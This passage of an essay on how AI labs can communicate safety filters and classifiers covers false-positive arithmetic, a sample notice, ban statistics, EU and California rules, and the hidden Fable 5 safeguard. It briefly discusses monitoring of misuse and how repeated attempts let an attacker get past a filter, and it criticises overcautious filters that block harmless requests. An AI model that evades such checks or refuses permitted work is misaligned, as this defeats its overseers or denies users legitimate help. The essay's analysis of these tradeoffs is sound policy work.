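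The setting still resembles a false positive, such as when an age model classifies an adult as a teenager. That adult has also received a worse result than expected from software they can't see. Kizilcec's results suggest that a brief reason at that moment could help, while most correctly classified users would hardly care about one. But his learners had no way to appeal, and an adult who wants to contest an age estimate may need the details that made those learners less trusting.

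Users want to know about the consequences as well as the procedure. Nanayakkara (2023) summarizes further work in which a short explanation of how differential privacy modifies people's data improved trust when researchers combined it with a list of who could still see what.

### The cost of admitting to AI

Disclosure can also reduce trust in someone who has done nothing wrong. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) consistently found that people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than those who said nothing. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students had 16% less trust in a professor who used AI for grading, investors had 18% less trust in a firm whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients had 20% less trust in graphic designers who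 disclosed it.

Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and softer wording didn't remove the loss. The loss was even larger when someone else exposed the AI use. Firms can still be tempted to stay silent. Suppose a firm would lose 18 points of trust by disclosing and 30 if it were exposed. It would then lose less trust on average by staying silent, as long as the chance of exposure was below 60%.

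An AI company that discloses a safeguard is in a somewhat different position. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy: people expect a professor to read students' essays, and using AI departs from that norm. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, their follow-up, develops this explanation. Nobody expects a human at OpenAI to read each request before ChatGPT answers, so a notice that software has filtered a request breaks no such norm. A watermark is closer to the professor's case because it can reveal the user's own reliance on AI. People would then trust the user less, even though the company made the disclosure.

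The finding about exposure applies better. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 also broke an expectation, that users of a paid model would get its best output or be told that they wouldn't. Outsiders publicized the safeguard within a day. For a product with millions of users and a published system card, the chance of exposure is much closer to 100% than to 60%.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared detailed accounts of how journalists had used AI in news articles with a one-line notice. Only the detailed version reduced trust, both in questionnaires and in decisions to subscribe. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to see more detail.

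Both versions made readers check sources more often, and the detailed one had a larger effect. Whether this counts as success depends on the purpose of the notice. A publisher that wants subscriptions would choose the single line, while a regulator that wants readers to be careful might prefer the detailed version, which people trusted less.

### What people do when nobody asks them to read

In most of these experiments, people read the explanation because a researcher gave it to them. A field experiment in Louisiana tested shorter messages on people who were just browsing the internet. The state had released CovidDefense, an app that warned people if they had been near someone with COVID-19. Such apps exchange random codes between phones over Bluetooth and don't need to record where people go, but many people feared that the apps tracked them.

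Dooley and colleagues advertised the app through Google, randomly varied which of 14 ads people saw, and compared how often people clicked. Some ads stressed the benefit to the user and others the benefit to the community. Some also mentioned privacy or explained what data the app collected. Dooley's thesis, *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022), includes the study.

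The results favored appeals to the common good. The effect of mentioning privacy depended on which appeal it accompanied and on the demographics of the people who saw it. One plausible reason is that a promise of privacy reassures people who were already worried but makes others start to worry. The click data isn't enough to confirm this, because the researchers didn't know what each person had believed about the app.

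Clicking is real behavior, but it takes much less commitment than installing an app and leaving it on. It is also an easier decision than most safeguards involve. People in Louisiana could ignore the app without losing anything, while a Discord user who ignores an explanation of age checks may lose access to a server. That user has more reason to read carefully, but also to be angry.

### General knowledge and support

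*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum and colleagues, 2008) is the best overall test of the deficit model, which blames opposition on a lack of knowledge. It combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more positive attitudes toward science, with a correlation of about 0.08 after adjusting for other differences between people.

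A correlation of 0.08 means that knowledge accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. If both follow a bell curve, about 53 in 100 people with above-average knowledge would have more favourable attitudes than average, compared with 47 in 100 of the rest. It is also uncertain which causes which, since people who like science may learn more about it.

The link varied little between countries but a good deal between fields of science, so the average is a poor guide to any one technology. In the German scanning survey, people with computer skills were slightly less supportive, a correlation about as weak as the average link in the meta-analysis but in the opposite direction. General science knowledge, such as knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms, is also very different from knowing whether an app uploads a passport. The meta-analysis is good evidence against expecting much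 from general science education, but weak evidence on whether a company should correct a specific false belief.

### When an explanation changes support

An explanation is most likely to raise support when it directly addresses a drawback that people care about and overestimate, and when they believe it. In the first survey by Cummings and colleagues, people who feared hackers became more willing to share when told there was no risk. A Discord user who objects only to uploading an ID might react the same way to learning that the company won't ask for one. But unlike the survey participants, who had to take the stated risk as given, a Discord user who remembers the 2025 breach can doubt what the company says.

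Support falls when an accurate explanation reveals a drawback that people had overlooked. The clearest evidence comes from Nanayakkara and colleagues, whose participants became less willing to answer honestly as the odds of discovery rose. Some fans of private browsing would presumably use it less if they knew that their employer could still see their browsing. A company can keep this support by being vague, as most of the browsers' texts were, but only by leaving people with a false belief.

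An explanation often changes nothing. People may not read it, or it may answer a question they didn't have. They may already understand the measure and object to it anyway, or they may doubt that the company will do what it describes. Clearer wording might help a confused reader, but someone who distrusts the company would need evidence that it keeps its promises.

None of these experiments tracked how explaining a real safety measure affected its survival. A company could easily run part of such a study by giving a random half of its users a clearer notice and comparing their beliefs, complaints and use of the product. This would show how the notice affected individual users, but not whether it helped the measure survive, because a company usually makes one decision for all users about whether to keep a measure. To test survival, researchers would need to vary the explanation across many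 measures, or across regions where the company can make separate decisions, and wait to see which measures lasted.

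## How AI labs should communicate measures with tradeoffs

Suppose an AI lab's classifier screens one million chat sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000. It therefore flags 950 harmful sessions and 19,980 harmless ones.

The lab can truthfully say that the classifier catches 95% of harmful sessions, or that it flags only about 2% of all sessions. A critic can also truthfully say that about 95% of the flagged sessions are harmless. People who hear only the lab's figures will probably far overestimate the chance that a flagged session is harmful, and people who hear both 95% figures may think one side is lying.

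People can also easily mistake a low flag rate for accuracy. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) repeats Anthropic's launch figure that more than 95% of sessions saw no fallback, but a filter that flagged 4% of sessions at random would produce the same figure.

### A sample notice

Suppose the classifier looks for requests about weapons and sends flagged chats to an older model. The lab could publish this notice:

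> From 1 March, a filter will check every chat for requests that could help someone build a weapon. If it stops your chat, you will see a message, and an older model will answer instead. We won't close your account because of one stopped chat. The filter will stop about 2 in every 100 chats. Out of a million chats, we expect about 1,000 to be harmful, and the filter should stop 950 of these and miss 50. It will also stop about 20,000 harmless chats, so about 19 in every 20 chats it stops will be harmless. People who ask about chemistry or biology will see it more often than others. If the filter stops your chat by mistake, you can press "Report a mistake" and a person will review it. We will publish the actual numbers in June.

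The notice starts with what will happen to the reader, because most people want to know that. It says early on that most stopped chats are harmless, so that a student who sees the message doesn't take it as an accusation.

It gives counts because people reason better with them than with percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely a patient with a positive bowel cancer test was to have cancer. The physicians got the test's error rates as percentages, and their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. The right answer was about 5%, similar to the share of this classifier's flags that are correct. Of another 24 physicians who got the same information expressed as counts, 16 found the right answer.

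Most people do worse than those physicians. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which using counts raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%. In their own study, many participants converted the counts back into percentages and got confused. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 160 gynecologists went from 21% correct to 87% after training in how to use counts. A lab can't train its users, so the notice tells them directly that 19 in 20 stopped chats are harmless and doesn't use "95%" for either figure.

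Mentioning the 50 missed chats informs the measure's supporters, who might otherwise assume that the filter stops everything dangerous. The sentence about chemistry and biology is included because an average doesn't show how unevenly a filter affects people. Even if the errors fell at random, someone with 100 harmless chats would have an 87% chance of at least one interruption.

The notice doesn't compare the filter with airport security or a spam folder. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) reviews twenty years of mistakes in explaining risks to the public, including telling people that they have already accepted similar risks. People can sensibly reject a small risk that brings no benefit even if they accept a large one that brings a large benefit. They also tend to notice when a company has picked the comparison to win an argument.

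"We expect" is honest here because the figure of 1,000 harmful chats is an estimate. In this example, only about one in 20,000 unflagged chats is harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 20,000 of them to expect to find one harmful chat. Reading that many is expensive and intrudes on users' privacy.

The lab should test the notice before publishing it. It could show a few hundred users the notice, then ask them how likely a stopped chat is to be harmful and what happens to the person's account. Fischhoff recommends finding out what people already believe, comparing it with what experts know, and writing the message to fill the gaps. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review of later research, also stresses evaluation and warns that changing a single feature of a message is unlikely to be enough.

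### What to say in an announcement

A lab that introduces several measures should announce them separately. The best evidence is the confusion that followed Apple's joint launch in 2021, though that is only one case. The drawback is that fewer people will read the third announcement than the first. An easier option is to describe each measure separately within one document. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) does this for the company's reports of child abuse images to NCMEC. From January to June 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. Readers worried about the classifier's mistakes can see how many reports depended on it.

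Discord's relaunch notice of September 2026 is a good model for how to order an announcement. In the summary, Discord first tells readers that more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age, then explains where to check their status, what information the company doesn't look at, and what to do about a wrong result. Discord also warns that the change may take a few days to reach an account.

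But starting with the majority can sound dismissive to everyone else. The title of Discord's notice, *Safer for Teens, Same Discord for Adults*, is wrong for an adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager. A lab can reduce this problem by mentioning the affected minority in the next sentence, as the sample notice does with chemistry students.

An announcement should also state what the measure doesn't do, because people will otherwise guess. In the private browsing experiment, one plain warning about employers seems to have removed most of that mistake. But each such statement is a promise, and a single exception can discredit it, as Discord's test in Britain did to its promise about video selfies.

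A lab's promises are more credible if outsiders can check them. The lab might let an auditor inspect the classifier, or give researchers a sample of its decisions with users' details removed. These checks take money and staff, and they give more people access to information that could help an attacker. Without them, though, a user who already distrusts the lab has little reason to believe the notice.

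### Error figures and what they leave out

Labs have begun to publish better figures on their detection systems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of a conversation right after each reply. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of those that most need human review.

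An outsider can't tell from those figures how often a flag is right, because that also depends on the share of conversations that are harmful. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the system would flag 780 harmful and 9,990 harmless conversations in every million, and about 7% of its flags would be correct. The conversations were also labeled "harmful" by another classifier, so the 78% measures agreement between two AI systems, which could both miss the same conversation. The system may be adequate for sorting conversations before human review, but it would be a poor basis for automatically closing accounts.

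Counts of bans and appeals are just as easy to misread, though they look simpler. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Those reversals equal about 11% of appeals and about 0.4% of bans.

Neither percentage is the error rate. If everyone who didn't appeal had deserved the ban, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If those people had been innocent as often as those who appealed, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, though some give up or never see the form. Reviewers can also reject a good appeal, and some reversals may be of bans from the previous half-year.

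The total number of bans is not a count of dangerous users either, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban. A lab could prevent much of this confusion by breaking bans down by reason and having reviewers recheck a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. If they rechecked 1,000 and found 20 mistakes, the lab could estimate that about 2% of unappealed bans were wrong, which would be far more useful than the appeal figures.

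### Appeals, critics and conditions for change

People can't correct a mistake they don't know about, so a lab should tell users when a measure affects them and how to contest it. The evidence that this calms people is modest because the online-course experiment was small. A stronger reason is that users' reports are an easy way to find false positives.

Reviewing the reports takes more work. If one in 20 people with a wrongly stopped chat pressed the button in the sample notice, reviewers would get about 1,000 reports per million chats. At five minutes each, those would take 83 hours to review. A lab with hundreds of millions of chats a day couldn't honestly promise that a person would look at each report, so it should promise less.

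Labs should also show a planned measure to its likely critics before launch. Fischhoff argues that consulting people early changes the relationship, because it treats them as able to suggest solutions as well as block them. He also warns that consulting them can reveal problems they had never imagined. But it can also give the lab a better design. If Anthropic had shown Fable 5's hidden safeguard to a few outside researchers, one of them might well have suggested the visible version before launch.

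Consultation can delay a release, and a participant may leak the plan. Labs can also use it to claim support. Anthropic said it sought comments on its revised biology filter from experts inside and outside the company, but readers can't tell from that statement who disagreed or what changed as a result. Publishing a short list of the objections and the lab's answers would help, even if the critics stayed anonymous.

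Finally, a lab can state in advance what would make it change the measure. Discord set five conditions for its relaunch, and users could hold the company to them, even though it met some only in part. For the example classifier, the lab might promise to narrow the filter if it stops more than 25,000 harmless chats per million, and to strengthen it if it misses more than 100 of every 1,000 harmful ones.

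The first condition is much easier to check than the second, because users report wrongly stopped chats but nobody reports a successful evasion. Public conditions will therefore tend to push a lab to loosen its filters unless it also pays for regular searches for what the filters missed. Opponents could also send harmless requests that look dangerous, to push the number of wrongly stopped chats over the limit.

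### What the law requires in 2026

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, already requires some of this. Companies above a certain size must publish reports on how they moderate content. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these reports must cover "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools, as well as complaints and reversed decisions. *Article 17* requires a service that restricts someone's content or account to explain why, disclose whether software was involved, and tell the person how to challenge the decision.

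Lawmakers wrote these rules with social networks and online shops in mind, and the rules fit chatbots awkwardly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) notes that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the law and that the official templates don't always suit such a service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers automated tools in two general sentences and leaves the figures to separate spreadsheets. It also explains that OpenAI reported warnings to users under suspensions. Anyone who read only the spreadsheets would think OpenAI had suspended more people than it had.

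On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks and give approved researchers access to data. OpenAI will also need an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It is still unclear how far these duties extend to chats without web search, where most refusals and fallbacks presumably happen.

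| Rule | What the company provides | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 15 | Accuracy and possible error rates of automated moderation, complaints and reversals | The public |
| DSA, Article 17 | Reasons for a restriction, use of automation and ways to challenge it | The affected user |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Technical documentation of the model | The EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model, on request |
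| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and transparency reports | The public, with redactions |

The code of practice in the third row is voluntary, and companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies keep the documentation for at least ten years, so a regulator may know much that users don't.

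California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law mainly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they manage them. The law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements can now lead to civil penalties, which gives a lab's promises more weight. But a filter that blocks thousands of harmless homework questions is not a catastrophic risk, and none of the four rules clearly obliges a lab to tell the public how often its chatbot wrongly refuses or downgrades a request.

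### Secret rules and secret measures

The usual objection to this openness is that it helps people evade the measure. That is a good reason to keep secret the exact topics, wording and thresholds that trigger the classifier, but a much weaker reason to hide that the lab checks chats for weapons requests and sends some of them to an older model. An attacker would learn about the measure from the sample notice but get little idea of how to reword a request.

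Zhang and colleagues set a similar limit on what they published. They listed what Claude records in each assessment, including the type of harm and a priority for human review, but gave only an illustrative version of the instruction that prompts the assessment. They published this in October, although Anthropic had been using the method since June. Anthropic had already reported in February that classifiers monitored users' chats, so only the new technique was undisclosed between June and October.

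Anthropic disclosed in the system card that Fable 5's hidden safeguard existed, but hid each use of it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's later statement that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

A lab has to decide separately whether to disclose that a measure exists, how it works, and when it acts. A user who relies on an answer needs to know if a safeguard has made it worse, since they might base a product or an experiment on it. If the measure only queues a conversation for review, notifying the user immediately matters less to an innocent person and could prompt a criminal to delete evidence.

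Keeping the rule secret doesn't fully answer the objection. Every visible refusal gives an attacker some information, and so does the miss rate. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of success. The lab can respond by closing accounts after repeated flags. For the most dangerous subjects, it could leave the miss rate out of the public notice, give it to an auditor or regulator, and say that it has done so. Supporters would then have to trust the auditor or regulator about how well the measure works, and some would overestimate it.

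Labs can tell readers what kinds of information they have withheld. California's law permits companies to redact trade secrets, though ZwillGen cautions them against removing so much that the disclosure becomes useless. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions. Readers who know what kind of information is missing can at least judge how much the rest of the document proves.

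### When disclosure backfires

A lab can disclose something where hardly anyone will find it. Sharon Goldman described the paragraph on Fable 5's hidden safeguard as buried in the system card. Fischhoff observed that telling people much more than they need to know can be, and look, deliberately unhelpful. He describes research on a type of artery surgery, which found that only a few of the many possible side effects should affect a patient's decision. Doctors shouldn't hide any of them, but above all they should make sure patients understand those few.

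A lab can follow the same advice by putting a short notice in front of the long document. But the lab chooses what goes in the notice, and Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 left out the hidden safeguard. A fixed rule would help, such as requiring the notice to mention anything that can change a user's answer, data or account. Outsiders could then compare the notice with the long document to find omissions.

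Labs also fear that frank error figures will produce hostile headlines, and sometimes they do. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. A campaign called No AI Lockout used these numbers to illustrate the scale of the problem. The Anthropic Verdict, an anonymous site, calculated that 99.88% of banned accounts were never restored and called this a sign of the company's indifference. The arithmetic is right, but Anthropic could have cited the same percentage in its favor, as the share of bans that stood. These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken.

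van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, note that many communicators hide their uncertainty for fear of how people will react. There is some encouragement for those who don't. Freiberger and Thomas (2023), in *Be clear, be trustworthy*, point to research in which people with strong prior beliefs trusted balanced information more. Fischhoff is less optimistic about the short term, and expects those who first "come clean" to get a mixed reception from an audience used to confident experts.

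Labs therefore have reason to fear publishing their false positives, particularly when their competitors publish nothing. Rules that apply to every lab would address this better than urging each one to publish despite the risk. If all labs had to report false positives in the same way, journalists could compare their figures instead of attacking the only lab that published any. The labs would need to use the same definitions, because one that counted warnings as suspensions would look harsher than one that didn't.

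Good communication can also turn into persuasion. In *Five rules for evidence communication* (*Nature*, 2020), Blastland, Freeman and colleagues say they want to help people understand what is known without leading them to a particular decision. This is harder for a lab than for a university, because a lab wants people to keep using its product. If it tests ten versions of a notice and picks the one that produces the fewest complaints, it may well pick the vaguest.

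The lab can instead pick the version that helps most people answer questions about the measure correctly, even if approval falls. It can also let a critic comment on the draft. But no wording is completely neutral. The sample notice puts the mild consequence first and the 20,000 harmless chats second, which makes the filter sound gentler than the reverse order would. It also omits the discomfort of having software read every chat. Someone who opposes the filter for that reason could fairly call the notice biased, even though every number in it is right.

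### When to change the measure

If people describe a measure correctly and still object to it, a better description won't help. To find out whether objections come from misunderstanding, a lab could survey people who complained about the example filter, correct any mistakes, and ask again. The correction might satisfy those who thought that a stopped chat meant a report to the police. Only a different filter would help a chemistry teacher who understands the current one but can't prepare lessons because of it.

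Fable 5's biology filter was one such case. Anthropic explained that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It also explained why biology is hard to filter, using the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from a component of snake venom. But students were able to ask their questions because of the retrained classifier, not these explanations.

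Some changes reduce one kind of error but increase another. Suppose the lab makes the example classifier less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions instead of 2%, but catches only 90% of harmful ones. Per million sessions, it now interrupts 4,995 harmless ones, 14,985 fewer than before, and misses 50 more harmful ones. That is about 300 fewer interruptions for each additional miss. Most people would accept that trade for requests that might produce rude jokes, but many would not for requests that might produce a biological weapon. A lab can't settle whether the trade is acceptable by explaining the classifier more clearly.

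A lab may have better options than moving a classifier's threshold. It can retrain the classifier, make the consequence of a flag milder, or treat some users differently. Anthropic, for example, has a verification program that gives life-science professionals less restrictive safeguards. This reduces false positives for the people who suffer most from them, but they have to identify themselves, which some will dislike for the same reasons others dislike age checks.

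Protests can also be about how a company behaved. Several critics of Fable 5's hidden safeguard, for instance, minded the concealment more than the restriction. Fischhoff suggests that people who feel badly treated often argue about risk because that is the complaint officials will listen to. A lab that answers them with more statistics will probably make things worse.

Fischhoff's goal for risk communication is "fewer, but better conflicts", and one way he gives to reach it is to redesign or drop unacceptable projects. But a lab shouldn't give in to every protest, because the people a safety filter protects rarely write in to defend it. Before loosening the filter, the lab should estimate how many harmful requests would get through and publish that estimate beside the number of complaints, unless the figure would help attackers.
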